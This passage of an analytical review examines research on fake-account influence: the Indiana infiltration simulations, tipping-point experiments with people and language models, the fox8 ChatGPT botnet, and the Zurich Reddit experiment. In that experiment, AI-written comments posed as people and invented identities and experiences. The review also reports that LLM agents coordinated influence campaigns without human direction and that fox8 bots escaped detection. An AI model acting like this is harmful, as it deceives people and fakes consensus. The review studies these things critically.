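That closes at most about a third of the gap. Truong and colleagues attribute the harm done by hubs to the crowding of authentic messages in the hubs' feeds, which would account for more of it. The selection rule may also contribute. The fake accounts follow and reshare one another, so a user with 50 fakes on the list may receive the same fake message from several of them, which makes a repost more likely. Feeds in SimSoM also hold only distinct messages, so a post that ten friends have shared takes up one place instead of ten. If this happens more often to authentic posts than to fake ones, authentic content loses places. Measuring how much each feature matters would require new runs with these features switched off one at a time.

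The effect of the posting rate, μ, should be tested separately. Truong and colleagues report that their results are robust to different feed sizes and values of μ, but the checks in their preprint's supplement use a network with no fake accounts. These checks show that quality is stable without fakes, not that the damage from fakes is stable. In the estimate, the share of the feed that fakes fill depends heavily on μ and not at all on feed size. At 10 per cent infiltration, fakes would fill 74 per cent of the feed if people posted something new a tenth of the time, and 24 per cent if they did so nine-tenths of the time.

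### Infiltration against appeal

The exposure shares also show how much the ranking of tactics depends on the settings compared. Truong and colleagues varied infiltration a thousandfold, but on their scale they could raise the appeal of fake messages only about sixfold.

At 1 per cent infiltration, fakes made up only 2.7 per cent of the accounts an average user followed. With maximum appeal, they took about 30 per cent of the places in people's feeds, roughly eleven times their share of the follows. At 10 per cent infiltration with ordinary appeal, they took between 50 and 60 per cent. An operator with 50,000 follows and maximum appeal therefore took at least half as many places as one with 500,000 follows and ordinary appeal.

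If the tests had stopped at 1 per cent infiltration, appeal might well have had the largest effect. The estimated loss of quality from infiltration at that level is only about five points, though the true loss is probably larger. The estimate also does not apply once fake messages are much more shareable than real ones, because even a very small number can then multiply.

A fair comparison would measure how much damage each tactic does for the same money or effort. The simulations don't include how much money or effort it takes to gain follows or produce catchy posts. Infiltration could still be the better choice for an operator who can get followers easily, for instance by having accounts follow each other in organised groups.

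### Sharing without believing

In Truong and colleagues' program, the appeal parameter affects only resharing. They call it "deception", so readers could easily mistake it for a measure of how many people a message fools.

Truong and colleagues had no data on appeal, so they picked a distribution that made simulated reshare counts spread out roughly as real ones do, with a few messages going viral and most spreading little. The real counts came from 110,224 tweets about COVID-19 that linked to news sources in March 2020. Nobody measured whether any of these tweets changed a reader's mind. For quality, the researchers used the ratings that NewsGuard, a company that assesses news sites, gave to those sources. Quality and retweets were almost unrelated in this sample (a correlation of −0.13), so the model draws quality and appeal separately.

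The simulations therefore compare two causes of reach, having followers and posting shareable content. They don't compare reach with persuasion, because the model doesn't include what a persuasion evaluation measures. A long, careful argument might change the views of most people who finish it but get almost no reposts.

Adding beliefs could alter the ranking. Suppose each fake message a user sees shifts the user's opinion by a small fixed amount, and that these shifts add up. A feed that is 30 per cent fake would then shift opinion more than one that is 50 per cent fake if its messages were twice as persuasive, since 30 × 2 is more than 50. The assumption is crude, but it shows that we cannot infer how persuasiveness would rank from the low ranking for appeal.

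Truong and colleagues compare their fake accounts to zealots, agents in other models that never change their view and can sometimes bring all the others to share it. But they note that SimSoM models only the accounts' power to suppress quality, not their power to produce agreement.

### Validating agent-based models

The problem with the 1 per cent figure is common in agent-based modelling. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) describes two old complaints. Social scientists thought the agents were too simple to stand for people and the models too loosely tied to data, so that results often reflected the modeller's assumptions. With enough adjustable parameters, such a model can fit almost anything. Attempts to replicate published models almost always failed, and some findings turned out to come from software bugs, as the Indiana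 group's 2017 result partly did.

A good fit has limited value even when the code is right. Larooij and Törnberg argue that agent-based models provide sufficient explanations, not necessary ones, because several different sets of rules can produce the same overall pattern. The early model's match with Twitter data therefore doesn't by itself show that its rules are the ones operating on Twitter.

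Larooij and Törnberg recommend operational validity as the standard, a term they take from the simulation researcher Robert Sargent. A model is operationally valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose, across the conditions in which people intend to use it. Realism for its own sake is not the aim. They also distinguish internal checks, such as varying the parameters, from external ones that use real data or human judges, and objective checks from subjective ones.

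By this classification, the Indiana group did a fair amount of validation. Changing the network and the settings is an internal, objective check, and comparing the popularity of stories with Twitter data is an external, objective one. But the threshold claim is about how feed quality changes with infiltration, not popularity, and neither Indiana paper compares that curve with measurements from a platform. In their survey *Patterns, Models, and Challenges in Online Social Media*, Di Marco, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) find the same gap across the field. They describe simulation models as good for exploring mechanisms and counterfactuals, but "often unvalidated" and of limited use for prediction.

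### Would language models make better agents?

Truong and colleagues mention large language model agents as a possible improvement. Each agent would read its feed and decide in words what to repost, instead of applying a formula. This answers the complaint about simple agents, and it has had some success. *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure?* (2026) lists studies in which simulated users formed echo chambers, connected with similar users, and produced networks with a few very popular accounts. It also notes that such agents have trouble reproducing toxic behaviour and that their posts lack variety.

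Larooij and Törnberg think language models will probably make validation harder. It is virtually impossible to say why a language model gave a particular output, and the same input can produce different outputs. The models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes when they play members of a social group. Their training data may cover the event under study, in which case a simulation could repeat what happened from memory instead of generating it from the agents' interactions. An agent may also "remember" things that never happened to it. In the studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed, many researchers checked only whether the behaviour looked believable, and even the most rigorous checks did not show operational validity.

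Researchers have since begun to work on the problem. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) says the field faces a "validation crisis" and compares the behaviour of simulated users with that of real users, instead of asking judges whether the output seems plausible. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) tests whether a simulation's conclusions survive small changes in its design. Such changes are a particular worry with language models because one agent's output becomes a message or a memory for the others, so a slight change in wording can spread through the whole run. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for robustness checks before researchers base scientific claims on these simulations.

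*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), which uses language-model agents, makes claims only about patterns, not exact values. The same limit would suit the Indiana models, although their agents are simple. In both versions, feeds get worse as fake accounts gain followers, but the 1 per cent figure comes from only one.

### The case for a simple model

Truong and colleagues argue that SimSoM's simplicity strikes a reasonable balance between realism and generality. The model includes a few features that most platforms share and leaves out those peculiar to each. They justify the fixed network by noting that people are slow to unfollow accounts. They also note that there are few alternatives to simulation, since platforms release little data and it would be unethical to expose real communities to harmful content in an experiment.

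The rules are also simple enough that anyone can work out on paper roughly what should happen, compare the answer with the simulation and look for the cause of any difference. The 0.64 above is useful for this reason, even though it is wrong. A similar check on thousands of language-model agents would be far harder.

The model's simplicity is harder to defend when someone uses the model to estimate a danger level. Truong and colleagues say that they left out search, personalisation and recommendations from outside a user's network, among other things, and that these could change how well each tactic works. On a platform that fills feeds mainly with posts from strangers, γ, the probability of following a fake account, no longer determines how much fake material people see, so there may be no dangerous level of γ to find.

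Where feeds do depend on the follower network, a direct test would need data on which real users followed a known operation's accounts and what those users then saw. Platforms hold both, but outside researchers have had to work with less. The closest they have come is measuring people's exposure to Russian accounts on Twitter in 2016.

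## Other tipping-point models and experiments

In a separate line of research, a small committed minority does tip a whole group, often at a sharp threshold. A committed minority never changes its position and keeps promoting it to others. The reported thresholds range from less than 1 per cent of the group to about two-thirds of it. They can't be compared directly with the Indiana group's 1 per cent, which is a level of infiltration. Most of them are shares of everyone in the group, and most concern which of two equally good names the group uses for something.

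### The naming game

The naming game is a model of how a group can settle on a shared word with nobody in charge. *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011) uses a version with two opinions, A and B, in which an agent can hold either or both. At each step, the program picks a random speaker and one of its neighbours as the listener. The speaker voices an opinion, choosing at random if it holds both. If the listener already holds that opinion, both agents keep only that opinion. If not, the listener adds it to the one it already holds.

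An agent that holds only B therefore needs two encounters with A to convert. It holds both opinions after the first and only A after the second. If it encounters B in between, it may go back to B.

Committed agents always hold A, and everyone else starts with B. Let p be the committed agents' share of all agents, and let n stand for the share of uncommitted agents in each state. If any two agents can meet, the share holding only B changes at the rate

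dn(B)/dt = −n(A)n(B) − p·n(B) + n(AB)² + n(AB)n(B).

The first two terms are the flow of B-holders who hear A from converts and from committed agents. The last two are the net return of undecided agents to B. While p is small, these flows balance and most of the population keeps B. This balance disappears at p = 0.098, where the share of the population holding only B drops from about 65 per cent to zero.

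Any finite population eventually converts through a lucky run of meetings. Below the threshold, the expected wait grows exponentially with population size, so doubling the population roughly squares the wait. Above the threshold, doubling the population adds only a fixed amount to the wait.

Small changes to the models' rules move the threshold. It falls to about 7 per cent if only the listener updates, according to *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (2015). It can lie anywhere from 10 to 40 per cent if some agents are more committed than others, according to the review *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017). The lowest figure comes from *Group interactions modulate critical mass dynamics in social convention* (2021), in which agents talk in groups of up to five, based on recorded contacts at a French high school. In one run, a single committed agent (0.3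 per cent of the population of 327) converted everyone else, but only when group members did not always accept the group's agreement.

Some rules produce no threshold. In the voter model, an agent copies a neighbour's opinion. Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues (2012), in *Evolution of Opinions on Social Networks*, note that opinion in that model shows no sudden transition as the committed share rises. The sudden transition in the naming game depends on agents needing more than one contact to switch, whereas in the Indiana models one exposure is enough for a repost.

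### A tipping point among people

*Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (Centola, Becker and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea on people. The researchers recruited 194 participants online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, everyone got a random partner from their group, and both typed a name for a pictured face. They earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Participants saw only their own and their partner's choices and did not know their group's size. Every group soon settled on one name.

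The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. According to *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), these were computer bots. In five groups, confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the group, and by the end an average of only 6 per cent of the other members were using the new name. In the other five, confederates made up 25 to 31 per cent, and between 72 and 100 per cent of the others adopted it. In one pair of groups, the new name took hold in the group with one more confederate but not in the other. The tipping point lay between 21 per cent, the largest minority that failed to spread the new name, and 25 per cent, the smallest that succeeded.

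Centola and colleagues explain the result with a model in which people remember their recent meetings and choose the name that would have earned them the most. The threshold is higher when people remember more meetings, because they are less likely to have met mostly committed partners by chance. Suppose that a quarter of the group uses the new name, and that a person switches when more than half of the partners they remember used it. Someone who remembers four meetings has a 5 per cent chance of having met at least three committed partners, while someone who remembers twelve has a 1.4 per cent chance of having met at least seven. Each person who switches then exposes others to the new name.

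The model fitted the participants best with a memory of 9 to 13 meetings, and correctly predicted 80 per cent of their choices. With a memory of that length, its threshold for a large population is 24.3 per cent. The threshold stays well below half even with memories of more than 100 meetings, and changes little between populations of 20 and 100,000.

Centola and colleagues do not expect 25 per cent to be universal. Ten groups playing a single game can't show that it is, though the contrast between the two sets of groups is clear. Andreoni and colleagues ran other controlled experiments on tipping in 2021. They found that measurable features of a group predict where its tipping point lies, according to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026).

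### Language models in the naming game

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) replaced the people with language models. Each agent chose between the letters Q and M after seeing a record of its last few rounds. Agents earned 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a two-player game and did not mention a wider population.

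Individual agents had no initial preference between the letters M and Q, but populations tended to settle on M. The researchers call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. They started populations in full agreement on one letter, then added agents committed to the other and looked for the smallest number needed to switch the group.

| Model | Agents in the population | Needed to overturn the weak letter | Needed to overturn the strong letter |
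|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 48 | 1 (2%) | 6 (12.5%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 24 | 0 | 10 (42%) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 70B | 24 | 11 (46%) | 16 (67%) |

Llama 3.1 agents abandoned the weak letter without any committed agents. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet came close to the human result in both directions. The Llama 3 figures are hard to compare with the rest because those agents remembered three rounds instead of five and the researchers ran that test only three times. All four models are several generations old.

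Newer work from the same group makes a single threshold for language models look even less likely. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect tipping*, calculated thresholds for every pairing of eight emotion words in large populations of four open models. In DeepSeek populations, a 3 per cent minority could replace one word with another, but reversing the change took more than 63 per cent. For another pair of words, no minority, however large, could make the change in one direction. A committed group could sometimes bring about such a change by promoting a third word first. These indirect routes were uncommon, and fewer than 10 per cent of those through a single intermediate word reduced the total number of committed agents needed.

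Committed agents can also prevent consensus without winning the others over. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026), making 10 per cent of the agents stubborn cut the share of runs that reached consensus from 100 per cent to zero for a Llama model, and from 91 to 70 per cent for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The population's average opinion barely moved towards the stubborn agents' position. Ten per cent is below many of the thresholds in the naming game, so a larger minority might still have won the population over.

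### Groups of people and AI agents

None of these simulated populations included people. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied groups that mixed people with AI agents. Over 40 rounds, random pairs described the same abstract shape, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the descriptions were. The researchers varied the share of AI agents and measured how alike the final descriptions were.

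The effect changed direction as the share of agents grew. When agents made up 12.5 per cent of the group, agreement was 8 per cent higher than in all-human groups. At 33 per cent it was 23 per cent lower, and at 50 per cent it was 14.5 per cent lower. At 75 per cent agreement recovered, but the groups settled on the agents' way of describing the shape. People had described rabbits and sitting figures, while the agents listed triangles and squares.

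These agents adapted to their partners and had no goal of their own, so they were not a committed minority. The nearest equivalent was a test at 33 per cent in which the researchers told the agents to stick more firmly to their own descriptions. Agreement fell by a further 9.6 per cent, but the agents' influence over the ideas in the final descriptions more than doubled relative to their influence over the wording.

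With a smaller version of the same model, still at 33 per cent, agreement was about the same as in the all-human groups. People were at first reluctant to copy partners they took to be AI, but did so as the agents' descriptions became the norm. An operator whose accounts pass as human would not face that reluctance.

### Silencing the other side

Bots might also win a debate by making their opponents go quiet. According to spiral of silence theory, people keep an opinion to themselves when they think they are in the minority. Their silence makes their side look smaller, so more of its supporters stop speaking.

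Ross and colleagues (2019), in *Are social bots a real threat?*, built a simulation based on this theory. It had 1,000 agents, half for and half against, according to The Star's *How social bots tip the scales in public debate on social media* (2019). Without bots, each side won half the time. When bots made up 2 to 4 per cent of the network, the side they supported could win about two-thirds of the time, depending on how densely connected the network was and where the bots were in it.

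The bots' side won about two in three runs, but it would have won half of the runs without them, so the bots changed the result in about one run in six. The runs started from an even split, where a small push matters most, and the same bots would probably achieve less against a clear majority. The best-connected agent's opinion became the consensus 60 to 70 per cent of the time, so one central account had about as much influence as all the bots together.

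### Influence from a single bot

Two other simulations go further and use just one bot. In each, most of its influence is indirect.

Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Indirect causal influence of a single bot on opinion dynamics*, simulated 100 agents whose feeds came from a recommender system. The system learned from past behaviour which opinions each agent was likely to engage with. No agent had a direct link to the bot, but the recommender could still show agents the bot's posts. The bot shifted the population's average opinion by about 5 per cent compared with identical runs without it. Only two or three agents engaged with the bot at any step, and the others changed their opinions because they saw posts from agents it had influenced.

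A bot can also distort the recommender. *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction* (2022), by the same researchers, describes how a bot's behaviour becomes part of the data the recommender learns from. If the bot engages with extreme posts, the recommender overestimates how much everyone else wants them. The Indiana models leave out this way of reaching people without winning followers. It is hard to scale up, though, because one bot among 100 users supplies about 1 per cent of the data, and on a platform with 100 million users an operator would need about a million equally active accounts to supply the same share.

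Keijzer and Mäs (2021), in *The strength of weak bots*, found that a bot can have more influence with fewer contacts. They arranged 144 agents in a ring, each linked to its 12 nearest neighbours, and gave each agent three beliefs. An agent was more likely to adopt a neighbour's belief if the two already agreed on other beliefs. The bot held one belief that nobody else started with.

A bot that posted constantly to many agents made its contacts so much like itself that they had nothing left in common with their other neighbours, and the belief stopped spreading. A quieter bot changed its contacts slowly, so they could still influence their neighbours. At one fairly low level of activity, a bot linked to 5 per cent of the agents spread its belief to about 84 per cent of the population, nearly all of it through other agents, while a bot linked to 95 per cent reached about 77 per cent. The gap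 between narrowly and widely linked bots was larger when the bots were very active.

This contradicts the Indiana finding that more followers always do more harm, but the two models measure different things. SimSoM's agents have no beliefs that could diverge, while Keijzer and Mäs count how many agents end up with a particular belief. Their bot also has no rival, which helps explain why its belief spreads to most of the population even in the weaker results.

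### What each fraction counts

| Study | What spreads | Contagion | What the fraction counts | Network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lou and colleagues | Messages | Simple | Chance that a user follows a given fake account | Artificial follower network | Sharp fall in feed quality reported from 1% |
| Xie and colleagues (2011) | One of two opinions | Needs two encounters | Committed agents among all agents | Fully mixed | Rapid conversion above about 10% |
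| Centola and colleagues | A name for a face | Complex | Confederates among all group members | Fully mixed, 20–30 people | 21% failed, 25% succeeded |
| Ashery and colleagues | A letter | Complex | Committed agents among all agents | Fully mixed, 24 or 48 agents | 0% to 67%, depending on model and letter |
| Ross and colleagues | Willingness to speak | Complex | Bots among all accounts | 1,000 agents, density varied | With 2–4% bots, their side wins 66% of runs instead of 50% |
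| Pescetelli and colleagues | An opinion on a scale | Simple | Bots among all agents (about 1%) | Recommender chooses what agents see | Average opinion shifts by about 5% |
| Keijzer and Mäs | One unusual belief | Simple, between similar agents | Agents linked to the only bot | Ring of 144 agents | Belief spreads further with fewer links |

The last three studies show that a few bots can shift an outcome, but none of them found a threshold below which bots are harmless.

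In the naming-game studies, partners meet at random, so the committed minority's share of the population is also its share of everyone's encounters. The closest equivalent on a social network is the exposure share. For the exposure share to reach 25 per cent, a user who follows 180 real accounts, the average in SimSoM, would have to follow 60 fake ones. To reach the 10 per cent threshold, the user would have to follow 20. With SimSoM's 500 fake accounts, these numbers correspond to infiltration of 12 and 4 per cent, well above the 1 per cent in the early model.

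The studies also use different definitions of tipping. Centola and colleagues counted a success when more than half of the uncommitted members had switched, while Ashery and colleagues required 95 per cent of recent encounters to end in a match. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the threshold as the smallest minority that flips the population in half of 200 runs. These different definitions may explain part of the spread in the published thresholds.

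### Conventions and political beliefs

In Centola and colleagues' experiment, participants had to coordinate on a name for a face. They had no reason to prefer any particular name as long as partners agreed, and anyone who kept the old name after the others had switched lost money. By contrast, a voter gains nothing by matching a random stranger's view on immigration, and may lose friends by giving up a view those friends share.

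Xie and colleagues wrote in 2011 that their model suits cases where people lose little by changing their opinion or do so without deliberation. The publicity was less careful about these limits. In Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute's *Minority Rules* (2011), the co-author Boleslaw Szymanski said that events in Tunisia and Egypt, where rulers had just fallen, appeared to follow a similar process. He also told Communications of the ACM that the result held for political views. Xie and colleagues also noted in the paper that the American civil rights movement began shortly after African Americans passed 10 per cent of the population. But a demographic group is not a committed minority in the model's sense, and one coincidence of dates is very weak evidence for a threshold.

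People also come to politics with views they care about. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional attachment to an established behaviour could make it harder to change. When they gave their simulated agents a bias towards the old name, the minority needed to be only slightly larger to replace it. However, those agents still gained by matching their partners, so the test does not cover people who have no reason to coordinate.

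Political campaigns also have opponents, and the 2012 model by Xie and colleagues reflects this with two committed groups, one on each side. If both are small, the existing majority survives until one group outgrows the other by enough to tip it. Sreenivasan, Xie and colleagues put the limit for equal groups at 16.2 per cent of the population each in *Evolution of opinions on social networks*, a conference abstract on the same work. Above that limit, the model's only stable state is an even split, and adding committed agents to one side shifts the balance gradually, with no tipping point. Many political disputes are probably closer to this situation than to that of a group that has agreed on a name and doesn't care which name it is.

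The naming game is a better model for behaviour that depends on what people expect of one another. Centola and colleagues suggest applying it to standards of civility on Facebook, bullying in teenagers' chat groups, and the Chinese government's use of undercover commenters to steer discussion towards national pride and away from grievances. Such an operation needs people to change what they say in public, which they can do without changing their minds.

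## Whether language models make infiltration easier

In the Indiana simulations, the researchers set each fake account's number of followers in advance, so the results don't show whether an operator with a language model would win more followers than one without. In principle, a language model could change how many fake accounts there are, how likely real users are to follow them, how appealing their posts are, how much they post, and how well they coordinate. It could also change how long an account lasts before the platform removes it, which the simulations leave out. There is field evidence on several of these factors, but the experiments that counted new followers all predate ChatGPT.

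### Socialbots before language models

*The Socialbot Network* (Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, 2011) describes an experiment in which 102 automated profiles ran on Facebook for eight weeks. The profiles had attractive photographs and posted random quotations from a website. They first sent friend requests to 5,053 users picked at random, and 19.3 per cent accepted. They then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6 per cent accepted. Among users who shared many friends with the profile, the rate rose to about 80 per cent. In total, 3,055 people accepted, an average of 30 per profile. Facebook blocked 20 of the profiles, all after users flagged them as spam.

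The acceptance rate of 54.6 per cent can't be compared directly with the 1 per cent infiltration in the simulations, because infiltration also counts people the account never approached. It equals the fraction of the community approached multiplied by the acceptance rate. To reach 1 per cent infiltration in a community of 10,000, or 100 followers, an account would have to approach 183 people at the 54.6 per cent rate, or 518 at the lower rate. At the experiment's pace of 25 requests a day, that would take one to three weeks. Reaching 10 per cent would take more than ten weeks even at the higher rate, and the account would have to approach nearly a fifth of the community, any of whom could report it. So if Facebook's users had behaved the same way in a community of this size, software that posted random quotations could have reached 1 per cent infiltration without a language model.

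For *Reverse Engineering Socialbot Infiltration Strategies in Twitter* (2015), Freitas, Benevenuto and colleagues ran 120 bot accounts for 30 days, varying each bot's stated gender, activity, method of writing and target group. The bots received 4,601 follows from 1,952 people, an average of 38 per bot, and more than a fifth of the bots passed 100 followers. Twitter suspended 38 of the 120.

The experiment's closest test of whether better text helps bots is its comparison of two writing methods. Half of the bots reposted other people's tweets as their own. The other half mixed such reposts with sentences from a Markov chain, a simple statistical method that chooses each word based on the words just before it. One tweet it generated was "I don't have an error in it :)". The writing method explained only 17 per cent of the variation in follower numbers when the bots targeted random users, and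 less than 3 per cent when they targeted software developers. Activity explained between 49 and 73 per cent. The more active bots did everything about twice as often, including following people, so they may have gained followers simply because more people followed them back.

If posting near-gibberish loses an account so few followers, fluent text may not add many. But the comparison understates the harm of bad writing, because Freitas and colleagues left the suspended bots out of this part of the analysis, and Twitter had suspended the bots with machine-made text more often. Also, none of the 120 bots could hold a conversation, which is the main ability a language model would add.

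Bots also won the most followers among developers who tweeted about the same subject and the fewest among developers who also followed one another. SimSoM, the later Indiana model, uses the most densely connected core of a political community on Twitter, so it may represent the kind of group that is hardest to infiltrate. In the Facebook study, however, people were much more likely to accept a bot's friend request if they had mutual friends. A tightly connected group may resist a bot until a few members have accepted it.

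The Twitter experiment doesn't show how likely a targeted user was to follow a bot. The bots had only 600 targets in total, so at least 1,352 of their 1,952 followers were people the researchers had not chosen, and the paper doesn't report how many targets followed.

### The fox8 botnet

The best-documented network of fake accounts to use a language model was discovered because its operator was careless. Yang and Menczer (2023), in *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet*, searched Twitter for "as an ai language model", a phrase ChatGPT often used when refusing requests, and found it in tweets from 9,112 accounts. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters were probably people quoting ChatGPT. Several of the others repeatedly linked to the same three websites, which posed as news outlets and copied articles from real ones. Of the 9,112 accounts, 1,140 linked to at least one of these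 sites. Yang and Menczer named this network fox8, after one of the sites.

The accounts mainly promoted cryptocurrency, so fox8 was a commercial scheme rather than an attempt to shape public debate. They posted selfies stolen from other sites and wrote original tweets, replies and retweets in fairly equal numbers. About 3 per cent of their tweets linked to the three websites. Each account followed about 13 others in the network, and this number varied so little that Yang and Menczer concluded someone had engineered the pattern. The bots also replied to and retweeted each other, and sometimes held conversations.

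The average fox8 account had 74 followers. About 14 of these were other fox8 accounts, and nobody has established how many of the other 60 were real people. Most of the accounts were more than seven years old, so some of the followers may date from long before ChatGPT. The accounts also posted fairly little, averaging about 150 tweets each.

| Accounts | Language model? | Outside contacts per account | Infiltration if all contacts belonged to one community of 10,000 |
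|---|---|---|---|
| Boshmaf and colleagues, Facebook | No | 30 after 8 weeks | 0.3% |
| Freitas and colleagues, Twitter | No | 38 after 30 days | 0.4% |
| Yang and Menczer, Twitter (fox8) | Yes | 60, over an unknown period | 0.6% |

The last column makes the bots look more successful than they were, because their contacts were scattered over whole platforms. The platforms, dates and methods also differ too much for a proper comparison. Still, there is no sign in these numbers that ChatGPT greatly increased the bots' follower counts. Each account would need about 1,000 followers to match SimSoM's most damaging level of infiltration.

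Language models did make bots clearly harder to detect. Botometer, the Indiana group's own bot-detection tool, rated nearly all the fox8 accounts as human. A classifier from OpenAI separated them fairly well from human accounts in a test set with equal numbers of each. But when Yang and Menczer applied it to 1,986 random Twitter accounts, it labelled 815 as bots. They checked the 250 highest-scoring by hand and found only a few that looked suspicious. Analysing accounts as a group worked better, because the fox8 bots shared links, hashtags and each other's posts in ways that unrelated people do not.

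Yang and Menczer warn that fox8 may not be typical of AI-run botnets. They could find it only because its operator failed to filter out ChatGPT's refusals, and the same search would miss botnets whose operators were more careful. They also note that Twitter had ended free data access for researchers, which makes it hard to repeat the study or look for a successor to fox8.

### The experiment on Change My View

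Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI-written comments to argue with members of Change My View, a Reddit forum of almost four million users. Members post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a symbol called a delta to any reply that changes their mind, even partly. The researchers did not tell the members or ask the moderators beforehand. They reported some results in an anonymous extended abstract, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025).

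The researchers assigned each post at random to one of three treatments. In the first, the language model received only the post. In the second, it also received the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from earlier posts. In the third, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had already won deltas. The personalised comments earned a delta 18 per cent of the time, the generic ones 17 per cent, and those from the specially trained model 9 per cent. Human comments earned one about 3 per cent of the time.

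The team commented on 1,061 posts but excluded those later deleted, which left 478. The deletions could have inflated the rates, for instance if authors who lost interest were more likely to delete their posts, but they probably don't explain the whole gap. If the three groups were about equal in size, roughly 70 comments won a delta. Counting every deleted post as a failure would then lower the overall rate to about 7 per cent, still more than twice the human rate.

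These are striking results for persuasion, but deltas don't measure how many people follow an account. Readers of Change My View see a comment because they opened the thread, whether or not they have heard of the commenter, and the abstract gives no follower counts. The nearest available measure of popularity is karma, the score Reddit users earn from other people's votes. The accounts collected more than 10,000 points between them, but without a figure for comparable human comments, it is hard to tell whether that is a lot.

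The experiment weakens the common argument that language models will make infiltration easier by winning people over with messages tailored to each of them. Personal details raised the success rate by only about one percentage point, well within the margin of error. Even without those details, however, the model could adapt to what the person had written in the post.

The comments are public because Reddit let the moderators release an archive. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 of them from 33 accounts. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* gives a higher total of 1,783. Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label each comment, and people checked samples of the labels. The account claimed an identity or experience of its own in 43 per cent of the comments, and referred to the identity of the person it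 was addressing or of a group in 46 per cent. In total, 67 per cent of the comments did at least one of these. Three-quarters appealed to outside sources such as studies or laws, and 65 per cent appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have. The invented characters included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to the moderators' post, reported in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

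Disagreement appeared in 93 per cent of the comments. The forum requires direct replies to challenge the post, which explains some of this, but Jaidka and Ahmed report that human commenters there agree and disagree about equally often. Their figures for human commenters come from earlier studies, not from the same threads. Jaidka and Ahmed also didn't compare the comments that won deltas with those that failed, so it is unknown whether the false identities helped.

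No forum member publicly suspected the accounts during the experiment, according to the abstract. Reddit banned them after the moderators disclosed the experiment in April 2025, so the ban doesn't show how long the accounts would have lasted without the disclosure.

The university told 404 Media that the researchers would not publish their results (*Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The reaction to the experiment makes other universities less likely to approve similar studies.

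### Simulated networks of AI agents

Partly for this reason, much of the work on coordination between AI-run accounts uses simulations. *BotVerse* (Allegrini and Spognardi, 2026) cites the ethical risks of studying autonomous agents on live networks. Its simulator takes in real Bluesky posts as they appear, but the agents interact only with each other. The paper demonstrates the simulator with a coordinated disinformation campaign.

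*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025) examines whether AI agents in an influence operation need a person to coordinate them. The researchers gave the agents different levels of "operational awareness", roughly how much each agent knew about the operation. The agents coordinated more when they knew more, and without human direction they reproduced patterns seen in real campaigns. The researchers also tracked how far the operation's hashtags spread among "organic" agents, which represented ordinary users.

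This is good evidence that software can take over some of the work of running a campaign. It is much weaker evidence about how ordinary people would respond, because language models also played the ordinary users. An agent may readily adopt another agent's hashtag only because of how language models treat text in their input.

Coordination also adds less in SimSoM than one might expect, since its fake accounts already follow and reshare each other. Only shares by accounts a user follows count there, so a thousand bots that retweet one another have no extra effect on a user who follows just one of them. On a platform that recommends posts based on their total likes and shares, the same thousand retweets could have a large effect.

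### The argument about swarms

Schroeder and colleagues argued in *Science* in January 2026 that language models will change the nature of influence operations as well as their cost. They define a malicious AI swarm as a set of agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight, and can work across platforms. One operator could run thousands of such personas. Neither fox8 nor the Zurich accounts fit this definition. Yang and Menczer describe the fox8 bots as following preset rules and using ChatGPT only for text, and a Zurich researcher read every comment before it went out.

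Schroeder and colleagues put counterfeit consensus first among the harms they describe. People judge a claim partly by how many others seem to accept it, which is reasonable when the others have made up their minds independently. If twenty unconnected people say that a bridge is unsafe, their agreement is informative, but twenty accounts run by one operator provide no more information than a single account. Simple bots can already repeat a message, but a swarm could make its accounts sound different from one another and place them in communities that rarely agree, so that an idea appears to have support on all sides.

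Schroeder and colleagues expect these harms mainly where platforms reward coordinated posting and have weak checks on who is behind an account. They also list trends that could reduce the harms, including growing public scepticism and a return to established news outlets.

Filippo Menczer, one of the 22 co-authors, made the link to the Indiana simulations in an article for The Conversation, reprinted by Stuff, a South African technology site. He writes that infiltration was "by far the most effective" tactic in his group's model. He adds that AI agents can gain followers by talking to sports fans about the latest game or to news junkies about current events, and can then make an idea look widely accepted. The argument holds only if language models win more followers, those followers do the damage that the simulation found, and the damage includes a false sense of agreement.

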